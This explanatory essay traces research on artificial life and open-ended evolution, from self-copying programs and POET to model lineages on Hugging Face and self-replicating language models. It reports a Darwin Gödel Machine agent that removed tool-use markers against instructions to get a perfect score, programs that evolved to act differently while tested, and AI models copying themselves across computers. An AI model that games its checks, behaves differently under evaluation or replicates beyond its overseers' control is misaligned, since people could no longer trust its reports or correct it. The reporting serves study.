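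Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the same researchers, have since revised that conclusion in *BFF*. They developed a test that recognises individual self-copying programs, so they could time when the first one appeared separately from the takeover. They then compared the interacting programs with several kinds of random search.

| How new programs arose | Average number tested before one copied itself |
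|---|---|
| Programs ran in pairs and rewrote each other | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs write shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| As above, but counting the value 64 as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. People who knew the language helped with the last two searches, so those searches are a poor model of an unguided beginning. The third row is stronger evidence against the earlier conclusion. Random bytes did better than the interactions themselves when drawn in the proportions that interactions produce, which suggests that interactions helped largely by making useful bytes more common. Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, because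 a self-copying program can spread only by overwriting others.

Other members of the original team asked whether programs that start from random code could also evolve to do something useful. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) divided 524,288 random Z80 programs among 32 niches, each with a different polynomial to calculate. Programs that answered correctly were more likely to get a partner in that round, but they still had to copy themselves.

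Copying and calculating evolved in the same programs. The first successful copiers used all 32 of their bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later copiers needed only a few bytes and left room for calculation. They took over even without tasks, because mutations were less likely to break them, but they took over much faster when there were tasks to solve.

Harder polynomials required a connection between niches. When 5% of partners came from the whole population, programs evolved that could calculate squares and cubes. In completely separate niches, programs solved only the simplest, first-order polynomials. Drawing 50% of partners from the whole population also gave worse results than 5%. Even when the researchers gave each task the entire population, programs solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks. Programs that had evolved for one task could serve as the starting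 point for another, much as Avida's simpler functions did.

This supports the idea that niches drive complexity, but the researchers supplied the niches, and having many of them was not enough unless programs could move between them. Populations also solved more of the harder calculation tasks when the computer did the copying for them than when they had to evolve a way of copying.

### When a high score defeats the purpose

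A fitness function rewards whatever it measures, which may differ from what the designer wants. Lehman and colleagues collected examples from researchers who had seen this happen. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them turning somersaults to keep moving. To prevent this, he had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

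Another group evolved repairs for a faulty sorting program and scored them by whether the output was in order. One repair always produced an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. Another experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the faulty scoring rule then gave perfect marks to it and others.

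Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes and chose from 90 submissions, so their collection shows that such failures occur in many kinds of system, but not how often they occur. They believe the most common surprise in the field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended.

In one experiment, digital organisms evolved to behave differently during a test. Ofria wanted to study how populations cope with mutations while preventing the populations from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each new mutant in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

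The test always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They passed the test and copied faster everywhere else. Ofria then made the test inputs vary as they did in the main environment. This helped, but some organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying at random, so one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main environment and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

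Selection favoured slow copying during the test and fast copying outside it, and the inputs differed enough for a program to respond to the difference. No organism had to represent the test or intend to deceive anyone. Cicala and colleagues saw something similar without a filter against fast copying. They penalised programs for the number of steps used while being tested on their polynomial, but not for steps used in copying. A storage location in the simulated chip was always zero when programs met a partner, and almost never zero during the test. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that checked this location and stopped early if it was not zero. This happened more often when the penalty was heavier.

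## Why have artificial worlds stopped producing novelty?

Tierra's programs evolved parasitism, resistance, cooperation and cheating, but they eventually stopped evolving new ways of living. *Open-Ended Evolution*, an account by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues of a 2015 workshop in York, reports that each run reached a state in which only neutral variants appeared. Life on Earth has kept producing novelty for nearly four billion years. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the difference and have built artificial worlds to test them.

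### What has to keep going?

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new adaptive forms. Artificial life researchers, who build lifelike systems to study life, use several criteria for open-ended evolution, and a system can meet one but not another.

The weakest criterion for open-ended evolution is continuing novelty of any kind. A program that repeatedly randomized a string of 300 bits would meet it in practice, though few people would call that open-ended evolution. The string has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible versions, so the program would practically never produce the same one twice.

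A stricter criterion requires new adaptations, but a dull system can meet this too. If selection always favours longer strings, every longer string is a new adaptation. Alastair Channon, a computer scientist at Keele University, therefore adds that adaptive success must accumulate, which rules out a population that loses old adaptations as fast as it gains new ones.

The most demanding criterion is continuing growth in complexity, either of the most complex organisms or of their interactions. At the York workshop, Channon questioned whether this criterion belonged in the definition of open-ended evolution, because including it would prevent researchers from asking whether open-ended evolution causes complexity to grow. His later procedure measures complexity, but only in systems that have already passed a test of adaptive novelty.

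No finite world can meet these criteria forever, because it will run out of memory or atoms. David Ackley, another participant, proposed a more practical standard called indefinite scalability. If diversity, for example, reaches a ceiling, a larger world should raise that ceiling, and a still larger one should raise it again.

### Counting what lasts

In the 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed activity statistics, which measure adaptive novelty by how long new things last. The researcher chooses which components to track, such as genes, genotypes or species. Each component has a counter that goes up by one at every time step the component exists. Total activity is the sum of the counters of all components present.

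When a component disappears, its count is removed from the total. If one gene has lasted 500 steps and another 300, total activity is 800. If a new gene replaces the older one at the next step, the total falls to 302. A world where novelties quickly replace each other therefore has low total activity, however many it produces. A separate statistic, new activity, measures whether components that have only recently proved useful keep appearing. Evolution counts as unbounded under this test if new activity stays above zero while total activity keeps growing.

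Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, applied the test to fossils and to Echo, a world designed by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Activity was unbounded among families of fossil organisms but not in Echo.

Components can also last by luck, so the researchers ran a neutral control, or shadow, alongside Echo. Whenever an agent was born in Echo, a random member of the shadow population reproduced, and whenever an agent died, a random member of the shadow died. Mutation rates were the same, so the two populations differed only in that selection had no effect in the shadow. Bedau and colleagues did not use a shadow for the fossils, because they thought a badly adapted family would probably have died out before leaving a trace. The assumption is reasonable, but it means life on Earth has passed a less strict test than artificial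 worlds face.

### What Geb showed

*Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes Geb, a world Channon designed so that only the agents' own actions determine which of them reproduce. Up to 400 agents live on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. An agent can turn, move forward, kill the agent in front of it or mate with it. Each agent's neural network controls these actions and takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. The genome, a string of bits that can grow longer, contains the rules by which the network develops. Geb has no fitness function and no food. Agents die only when others kill them or when a newborn takes their place.

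In every run, the first species to dominate turned in circles while trying to kill and mate at the same time. Its members kept each other moving because each used its neighbours' signals as inputs. Rebels then evolved that could turn to face a circling agent and hold their direction while attacking it. Later agents were different again, but Channon could not work out what most of them were doing.

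After Geb passed Bedau and Packard's test, Channon found two flaws in it. The shadow population drifts further from the real one as a run goes on, so the comparison becomes less fair. Also, if a world can hold only a limited number of components, a single gene that never dies out is enough to make average activity grow without limit.

Channon corrected the second flaw by also requiring the median to grow. He corrected the first by comparing the two populations every 1,000 steps and then resetting the shadow to match the real one. A gene's adaptive activity is the number of these comparisons in which it is present in the real population, minus the number in which it is present in the shadow. For example, a gene present in the real population for ten comparisons in a row, but in the shadow for only three of them, has an adaptive activity of 7. A gene present in both populations for all ten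 has an adaptive activity of 0, because it would have lasted just as well without selection.

A gene with no effect on fitness is as likely to score below zero as above it. The lowest score in a run therefore indicates how far chance alone can move a score, and a gene counts as adaptive only if it scores at least that far above zero. By this revised test, evolution was unbounded in 15 of Geb's 20 runs. In three of the other five, the population effectively died out, and in two the only surviving species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes similar failures in an earlier set of runs to Geb's small populations.

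The revised test is hard to pass with a system that is clearly not lifelike. In 2005 Adam Stout and Lee Spector tried to do so with systems that included populations under pure genetic drift and populations whose fitness function changed at regular intervals, but none passed.

But passing does not require much visible invention. The number of different genes in Geb did not keep growing, so total activity grew only because the genes in use had lasted longer and longer. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) object in *Open-endedness* that such worlds are "a far cry from nature", whatever the statistics show. An observer sees creatures learn to chase each other or grow faster, and little else. Channon himself calls it a significant weakness that new behaviour in Geb soon becomes impossible to identify. The statistics are good evidence that evolution kept producing useful genes, but nobody knows whether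 those genes did anything interesting.

### More encounters, bigger worlds

Geb was partly a response to the idea that evolution stalls when organisms interact too little, which resembles Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis. Its result supports this idea, but interaction has not been enough to prevent stalling in other systems.

de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied Channon's procedure to ToLSim, a world whose agents gain energy by eating each other. The agents inherit traits such as speed, lifespan and the sensors with which they detect prey. Total activity seemed to keep growing in eight of 20 runs. After the correction for luck, it did not keep growing in any of them, and new activity was almost always zero.

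The researchers judged the curves by eye. They also treated each value of a trait, such as a speed of 3, as a gene, and they suggest that tracking species instead might give a different result. Even so, the lack of new activity in all 20 runs is fairly strong evidence that predation alone doesn't keep evolution going. Most of ToLSim's traits are single numbers, which leaves little room for predators and prey to evolve anything new.

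Populations in large artificial worlds can also lose their variety, so small size may not be the only reason novelty stops. *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata* (Chan, 2023) describes large simulations of Lenia, run with parallel computing, in which the value of each point on a grid changes smoothly in response to the values around it. Some patterns in Lenia hold together and move like microscopic animals, and in these simulations they could also reproduce. The populations were varied for a time, but then tended to converge on patterns that spread quickly.

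Geb gives a better idea of how much extra scale can help. Channon tested it in worlds of increasing size, and measured complexity as the largest number of genes that helped build any one agent's network. In *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, he reports that this number kept rising with scale throughout the range he tested. But each doubling of both the world's length and the limit on neurons added fewer than two genes. At that rate, a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents, each with up to 160 million neurons, would produce agents with at most about 53 such genes. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has about 20,000 genes. Genes in Geb and in worms are not equivalent, but the gap is so large that more computing power alone is very unlikely to close it.

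### Selecting for difference

A fitness function can stall evolution in a world of any size. Selection discards variants that do not immediately raise the score, including any that could have led to better ones, and the population converges on one solution. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search removes the goal and instead breeds from the candidates whose behaviour differs most from that of earlier candidates.

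Novelty search can work better than aiming at the goal. Stanley and colleagues describe a population of simulated two-legged robots that could not walk. Novelty search produced robots that walked, and on average they walked significantly better than robots bred conventionally to walk well. A robot that falls over in a new way may be closer to taking a step than one that falls a little further forward.

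However, rewarding novelty requires someone to define what counts as different. If the computer compares robots only by where they stop, it will treat a hopping robot and a crawling one that stop in the same place as identical. Taylor and colleagues point out that researchers have to choose this measure as carefully as a fitness function. Rewarding novelty also cannot produce more of it than the system can generate.

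A recent attempt to rely less on fixed goals had only a small effect. In *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), Lorantos and Spector ranked Lenia patterns against each other by how stable, distinctive and rare they were. In 50 trials of each method, ranking produced 0.91% more variety than selection for stability alone, but 1.06% less complexity, measured by compressed file size. Lorantos and Spector suggest that the patterns had become more modular, but a fall in measured complexity is no evidence of open-ended growth. Both methods used an algorithm that already preserves diversity, which may be why the results were so similar.

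### POET: problems that evolve with their solvers

Novelty search changes what selection rewards but usually leaves the environment fixed. In 2019, Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley built a system that changes the environment too. They called it POET, for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer. Its solvers are neural networks that control a two-legged simulated robot, and its problems are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. POET starts with one easy course and one network, then repeats four operations:

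- **Training.** Each network practises on its own course. The computer tries many slightly altered copies of the network, then shifts the network towards the changes that scored well.
- **Generating courses.** When a network does well enough, POET makes altered copies of its course, perhaps with wider gaps or taller stumps.
- **Filtering.** POET tests an existing network on each new course. It rejects the course as too hard if the network scores below 50 and as too easy if it scores above 300. For comparison, a network has to score at least 230 and reach the end to solve a course. Among the courses that remain, POET gives priority to those least like earlier ones.
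- **Transfer.** From time to time, POET tries the networks on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, either at once or after brief training, a copy of the visitor replaces the resident.

Transfer matters because the best preparation for a course may be practice on a different one. In one run, a network learned to cross flat ground with one knee dragging. A copy of it had to stand up to get over the stumps on another course. When POET moved the upright copy back to flat ground, it did better than the original network.

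The team then trained new networks directly on courses that POET had generated and solved, using the same training method. These networks got stuck. On a course with wide gaps, for example, a network learned to stop before a gap because falling in carried a penalty. Increasing the difficulty step by step from flat ground to the target course also failed on the hardest courses, as did running POET without transfer.

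These comparisons are good evidence that a varied set of problems can lead to solutions that direct training misses, as the simpler functions did in Avida. POET's courses also acted as niches, and solvers had to be able to move between them, as did the programs that evolved to calculate polynomials.

In 2020, Wang and colleagues counted how many of POET's courses were both new and eventually solved. In the original system, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds of training, because a few numbers for gaps, stumps and roughness can describe only a limited range of courses. The team replaced those numbers with a small evolving network that could generate ground of almost any shape, and the count was still rising after 60,000 rounds.

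This is the clearest case in which a small space of possible forms caused the stalling and a larger one reduced it. But the robot's body stayed the same, and its only task was to walk across a two-dimensional landscape. A larger space isn't enough by itself. At the York workshop, Steen Rasmussen warned that adding complexity to a chemical system without a guiding principle is likely to produce only "black tar".

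### Using language models to find novelty

Computer code can describe far more worlds than POET's landscapes, but most random code does not run, and most of the worlds that code could produce would be dull. Some researchers now use models trained on human text and images to avoid both problems.

In OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang, Antoine Cully and Clune presented in 2025, a language model writes the code for new tasks in a simulated world, including the rules for success. It then compares each task with similar earlier ones and classifies it as interesting or not. A separate learning program trains a robot on the interesting tasks. The language model replaces both POET's list of obstacles and its measure of difference.

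ASAL, a search method that Akarsh Kumar and colleagues also published in 2025, uses a different kind of model, one trained to match pictures with captions. The model converts each picture into a list of numbers, and ASAL searches for simulations whose pictures keep producing lists unlike the earlier ones. By this measure, it found grid worlds about as open-ended as the Game of Life, a set of simple rules that produces moving and growing patterns.

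Digital Red Queen, released by Kumar and another team in January 2026, brings back competition. It uses Core War, a decades-old game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. A language model writes and revises the warriors. In each round it must produce one that can defeat the winners of all the previous rounds, so the goal changes every round.

Over many rounds, the warriors did better against human-written opponents they had never met. Warriors from independent runs also became more alike in behaviour, although their code remained different, which the team compares with convergent evolution in nature. Competition therefore produced more general skill, as Dawkins would expect of an arms race, but it also led different runs towards the same strategy, so this progress at a task is not evidence of unending novelty.

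All three systems depend heavily on people. In Digital Red Queen, people chose the game, wrote the language model's instructions, and decided to keep warriors that differed in how much memory they used and how many processes they started. The language model also learned to program from code that people had written. OMNI-EPIC's judgements of what is interesting come from human text, and ASAL's measure of novelty comes from human pictures and captions. These sources are vast, so such systems may run for a long time before exhausting them. But if a model does not learn from the new worlds, its standard for novelty or interest will stay the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, also relies on a language model trained on human work.

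### Rival claims in 2026

Whether any artificial world is open-ended still depends on the test. Geb is the strongest candidate by activity statistics. As of 2024, it was the only self-contained artificial system to have passed Channon's revised test. A world built by Peter-Paul Pichler had passed the original test, and ToLSim has since failed the revised one. Channon does not regard the problem as solved, and describes faster growth in complexity as the grand challenge for this kind of evolution.

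The *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) summarises two other worlds with partial claims. In Genelife, a variant of the Game of Life, each living cell carries genes for its own rules, and new activity stayed positive in several versions. In Stringmol, an artificial chemistry, molecules evolved a series of defences against parasites. Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham, who studied those defences, argue that general statistics are only a starting point, because researchers also need measures designed for the innovations that arise in each system.

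In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different test, in which an observer tries to predict what a system will produce next. The system is open-ended if its later products become harder and harder to predict from what the observer has seen so far, but seeing more of them makes them easier to predict. Random noise fails the test because nobody can learn to predict it. They count the Go-playing program AlphaGo as open-ended within Go, but not a language model trained once on a fixed collection of text.

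The test can be applied to systems that do not evolve, and it excludes both noise and endless repetition. But its result depends on who is observing and for how long. An expert may stop learning from AlphaGo's games long before a beginner does. Stanley and colleagues accept that some of this subjectivity may be unavoidable, since a bicycle's gears count as an innovation only where people want to climb hills.

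## Do today's AI systems meet the conditions for evolution?

Researchers built Tierra and Avida so that programs could evolve in them. Companies build AI systems to do a job, but people also copy these systems, change the copies and keep the ones that work best. Lewontin's three conditions don't settle whether that is evolution, because almost anything people copy shows some variation, some heredity and some differences in reproduction. The answer depends on how much of each there is, what varies, what the copies inherit, who makes them and who selects among them.

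### Why copying and competition are not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that people talk too loosely about evolution. He was answering a claim that selection is as inescapable as gravity wherever actors compete for limited resources and can pass on their characteristics, and he said we have to ask how much selection there is. Price's equation gives the change in one generation, but the changes add up only if later generations keep them.

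Companies compete, fail and occasionally produce spin-offs, but a spin-off may not be much like its parent. If each spin-off keeps half of what made its parent distinctive, only a sixteenth is left after four generations, so it hardly matters which of the original companies did well. DNA copying is far more accurate, with about one error per 100 million bases in each generation. Yudkowsky says a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread. At that error rate, a gene of 1,000 bases has about a 99% chance of passing through all 768 unchanged.

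He also argued that most of a company's complexity comes from its designers rather than from selection, even if bankruptcy removes the worst designs. If one company in eight survives, survival supplies only three bits of information about what works. A business plan can contain thousands of bits, which people worked out by thinking.

Copying can also be too accurate for evolution. Yudkowsky imagined tiny machines that build copies of themselves from encrypted instructions, so that one wrong bit would scramble the whole text. Nearly every copy would be exact or useless, so selection would have almost no working variants to act on.

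Yudkowsky concluded that complex adaptations need more than replication. Individuals must also differ substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce, and these differences must stay correlated. Offspring must inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations, and newborns must keep replacing a large part of the population.

A reader's comment under the post adds a qualification. Suppose each machine has a separate switch that stops it from replicating, and a mutation disables the switch in one of them. That machine's descendants could multiply without limit after a single step of selection, though they are no more complex than their ancestor. A few generations may therefore be enough to do harm even if they are too few to build anything elaborate.

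### Family trees on Hugging Face

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they largely determine what the model can do. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. Other people then fine-tune a copy (train it further for a particular purpose), compress it to run on cheaper computers, or merge it with other models.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. They drew family trees from the links that developers record between a model and its parent. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Only two of its 18 children had children of their own. Some other lines were nearly 40 generations deep.

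A fine-tuned model inherits a great deal from its parent because it starts with the parent's weights. Laufer and colleagues, however, compared models' listed traits, such as licence, languages and task, rather than their weights. They treated these traits as each model's DNA, then repeated the analysis with the written documentation. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, as we would expect from heredity, but siblings tended to be more alike than parent and child.

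Random mutation would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If each child changed one in ten of its parent's traits at random, it would share 90% with the parent but only about 81% with a sibling. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if they tend to change in the same direction. Licences differed in about 15% of the 320,065 parent-child pairs, and the usual change was from a restrictive licence to a more permissive one, sometimes against the parent's terms. Lists of supported languages became shorter and shifted towards English. A child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

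Laufer and colleagues suggest that these changes are responses to pressures such as demand for English-language products. But some may only be changes in documentation. For example, a model whose list of languages has shrunk to English may still be able to answer questions in French. About 30% of the derived models had documentation labelled as automatically generated, and the researchers acknowledge that changes to the site's forms affect what developers report.

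The directional changes alone are also not evidence of selection, because differences between parent and child belong to the transmission term of Price's equation. To measure the selection term, we would need to know whether models with permissive licences leave more descendants than others.

People copy AI models, decide how to change them and choose which ones to build on. Someone who fine-tunes a model on legal documents knows beforehand what the change is for, whereas a mutation in a bacterium has no purpose. This process is closer to Yudkowsky's companies than to natural selection, except that copying weights is far more accurate than founding a spin-off. The lineages are also young, and even 40 generations is few compared with the 768 in his example. A developer who trains a new base model from scratch starts a new lineage.

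### Agents that rewrite their own code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI systems write the changes themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber earlier proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible for most practical changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing.

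Their system works on coding agents. An agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which gives the model tools and organises its work. The language model stays the same throughout, so only the surrounding code evolves. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then had four steps:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but any agent in the archive can be chosen.
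2. The parent examines records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The program tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks tested from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained more precise editing tools and had begun to try a problem several times and choose the best solution.

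The gains carried over to another test and another language model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks tested and the evolved one solved 59.5%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that AI systems now come close to full marks on SWE-bench. That makes these scores less impressive, but the comparison still shows that the new code helped.

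Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. When the first agent made all the changes instead of its descendants, progress soon slowed. The system also did worse without an archive, when it always built on the latest working agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents, and the archive preserved such agents. In Avida, a few harmful mutations similarly led to complex functions.

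Heredity in this system is excellent, because a child keeps all the code that its parent does not edit. The agents also differ in their code and in how many children they have. But the system's achievements owe a lot to the language model. Picking the best of 80 agents supplies just over six bits of information, and repeated choices of parents add some more. A new editing tool can take dozens of lines of code, which the language model writes in one step.

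People also wrote the fitness function, and one agent found a way around it. In a separate run of 150 rounds, the researchers tried to stop the language model from claiming to have used a tool when it had not. The system inserted markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the scoring program counted this as imitating a tool's output. One agent removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through a real improvement.

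The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and such cheating was more common when they left it visible. As with the program that deleted the files of correct answers, the change raised the score but defeated the purpose of scoring. The agent could alter the evidence used to choose parents, even though it could not alter the program that chose them.

Later systems change the rules of selection as well as the agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of clades, meaning an agent together with its descendants. An agent with a poor score can therefore be worth developing if its descendants do well. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. This procedure was one of the fixed parts of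 the original design, but people still have to decide what counts as success.

### A language model with a genome

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model produces the variation but does not reproduce. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a manuscript submitted to the journal *Artificial Life*, Hintze (2026) asks whether a language model can be a replicator that evolves.

The easiest way for a model to reproduce is to copy the file that contains its weights. A computer normally copies files exactly, so each child is identical to its parent and the lineage cannot evolve. If several different models copied themselves this way, selection could still favour the one that spread fastest. But no new variants would arise, so the process would stop, as it did in the earlier example with three variants.

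Hintze therefore gave models a genome, which is a short program that also serves as text for training. Each generation involves three steps:

1. The computer runs the genome, which writes a second program for building and training a new model.
2. The second program trains the new model on the text of the genome until the model can largely recite it.
3. The computer gives the new model a fixed opening phrase. The model continues with a genome of its own, which starts the next generation.

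The model produces its genome one character at a time. Because each choice is partly random, it sometimes makes mistakes, which are the mutations. The surrounding system, which Hintze calls the box, runs the programs and samples the characters but never edits a genome. It also stops each new model from reading its parent's files, so a model can inherit only the genome.

The large language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, a 1,791-character program that built a model with about 1.2 million weights. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies. All the mutants failed, because almost any change to a short program breaks it. Hintze then added comments, which the computer copies but ignores when it runs the program. In one model, "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of its children inherited the error. The models could reproduce and pass on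 their mutations, but selection had not yet improved anything.

### Better copying in sixteen generations

To leave room for improvement, Hintze built a model that was bad at copying itself, with only about 5.5% of its offspring being exact copies. Its genome contained 48 lines of simple arithmetic, which together determined properties such as the model's size and how quickly it learned. The program skipped any line it could not read, so a damaged line could not stop it from running.

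Each generation had 100 models with equal computing budgets. A working model's number of offspring, rounded down, was:

(budget − cost of the model's own training) ÷ cost of one offspring

The budget was 40 trillion calculations. Training the ancestor used 15.6 trillion and each offspring took 1 trillion, so the ancestor had 24 offspring. The box then pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 models at random, without scoring their ability to copy. A model that needed fewer calculations for training had more offspring, and one that copied accurately had more offspring that worked.

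After 16 generations, 92% of a working model's offspring were exact copies on average. Two mutations account for the improvement.

| Generation | Change | Training cost (trillion calculations) | Exact copies among offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (the ancestor) | 15.6 | 2 of 24 |
| 2 | Slightly larger model | 18.5 | 12 of 21 |
| 3 | Faster learning | 14.5 | 21 of 25 |

Each mutation deleted a line break, which joined two lines of arithmetic so that the program could read neither. As in the wrinkly spreader, damage to existing instructions was an advantage. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

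This is natural selection by Lewontin's definition, and the limited computing budget played the same role as processor time in Tierra. But the population nearly died out: only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked in each of generations 1 to 3. With only one population, we also cannot tell how often such a population would survive. By Yudkowsky's standard, two useful mutations in 16 generations are a start but not a complex adaptation.

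The rule for choosing parents mattered too. In an earlier experiment, Hintze gave models more chances to reproduce if their training used less computation, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant with damaged settings hardly trained at all, so it used very little and filled 99 of the 100 places for parents in generation 17. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

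### What selection kept and what it neglected

Hintze also followed three single lineages for longer. In these, a program tested several offspring at each step and continued with the best, so the method was closer to breeding than to natural selection.

Selection favored one lineage for copying itself accurately with little computation. The number of calculations per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion. The lineage also lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to what came before. The model could still reproduce the genome by storing which character belongs at each position. Spiegelman's RNA had likewise lost the genes it needed outside the test tube. The model's genome also contained a short story that affected selection only through the computation needed to copy it. After 300 steps, the story had shrunk from 2,141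 characters to 1,282 and its meaning had drifted.

Another lineage carried 100 facts as questions and answers. Selection again favored only copying that was accurate and used few resources. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. No mutation improved the lineage's copying.

The third lineage had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones in a simulated world. Its genome included 64 letters that controlled its movements, and Hintze designed the training so that about four of them changed in each offspring while most of the genome stayed the same. The ancestor got 47.5% of the trials right. After 107 steps the lineage got them all right, using a simple memory to combine what it saw at different moments.

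A search that changed the same 64 letters without a language model improved about as fast, so the language model did not speed up the adaptation. The parts that the task did not test drifted here as well. One mutation doubled the resources needed for copying in many offspring, and another made the lineage unable to write three of the twelve letters it used.

If selection rewards only some of a model's abilities, the others may decay. This risk is greatest when each generation has to learn everything again. A copy of a model's weights would keep the unused abilities, at least until someone trained it further.

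### When mutation switches itself off

Training a new model in every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze tried a method that needed less. Each model wrote a program that copied its weights with small random changes. The weights were now the genome, and selection favoured models better at the block-catching task. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

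The models' success rate rose only from 50% of trials to an average of 57% to 60%. The same random changes affected both the copying program and the part that controlled movement, and most changes that altered what the model wrote broke the copying program. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out.

Twelve of the populations with the highest mutation rate stopped evolving instead. In each, a mutation had turned part of the line of code that altered the weights into a comment, so the program copied the weights exactly. Models with this mutation had no defective offspring, and they took over. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero to prevent this, all 80 new populations died out.

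Selection tends to lower mutation rates in living things, but no organism can copy itself perfectly, so some variation always remains. In computer programs, which can copy themselves perfectly, selection for reliable copying can eliminate mutation. The lineage then loses the ability to adapt by mutation.

### Could a large model do the same?

Hintze asked other language models to write a working genome. Five of nine leading models succeeded, and so did two of seven smaller open-weight models, the smallest of which had 27 billion weights. None of 18 even smaller models did. Several current systems therefore seem able to write the first replicator.

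Building a capable child is much harder. A large model's knowledge cannot fit into a short genome, so the child has to learn from text that its parent writes. Hintze tested this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models in its family, with 0.6 billion weights. Its developers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The child learned from up to 2 billion tokens of its parent's text, which took about two days on a specialised processor or three on a consumer graphics card.

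The child learned to copy its genome well, but on standard tests its advantage over guessing was only about a third of its parent's. More training would help, although the results do not show whether the child would catch up. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, because models trained on other models' output tend to lose rare knowledge. Giving each of 100 children five times as much training would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. A large company could use far more computing power, so training time is a bigger obstacle for amateurs and escaped models than for developers.

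A model could also copy its weights and then fine-tune the copy on text, which it would also vary and pass on. Hintze did not test this, and suggests calling it Lamarckian self-modification instead of Darwinian evolution, because the child would inherit what its parent had learned. But Lewontin's conditions do not specify how variation arises or how offspring inherit it. If some copies left more descendants because of what they had learned, and their offspring inherited it, selection would occur. People already do part of this when they fine-tune models from Hugging Face, but whether a model could keep the process going without them is untested.

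Anthropic said in October 2026 that medium-sized AI models can already carry out many of the steps needed to copy themselves across computers but struggle to complete the whole process reliably (Geo News, 2026). Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that the work was interesting but showed signs of exaggeration (Geo News, 2026). Even reliable copying would not amount to evolution, because evolution requires variation and exact copies do not vary.

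### AI systems that help to build their successors

AI systems can also influence later generations without copying themselves. In recursive self-improvement, they help design more capable successors, which then do the same. A successor can benefit from code and methods that its predecessor helped develop, even if it doesn't inherit the predecessor's weights. The company builds the new model and decides whether to keep it.

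Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of research progress, and Anthropic acknowledges that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

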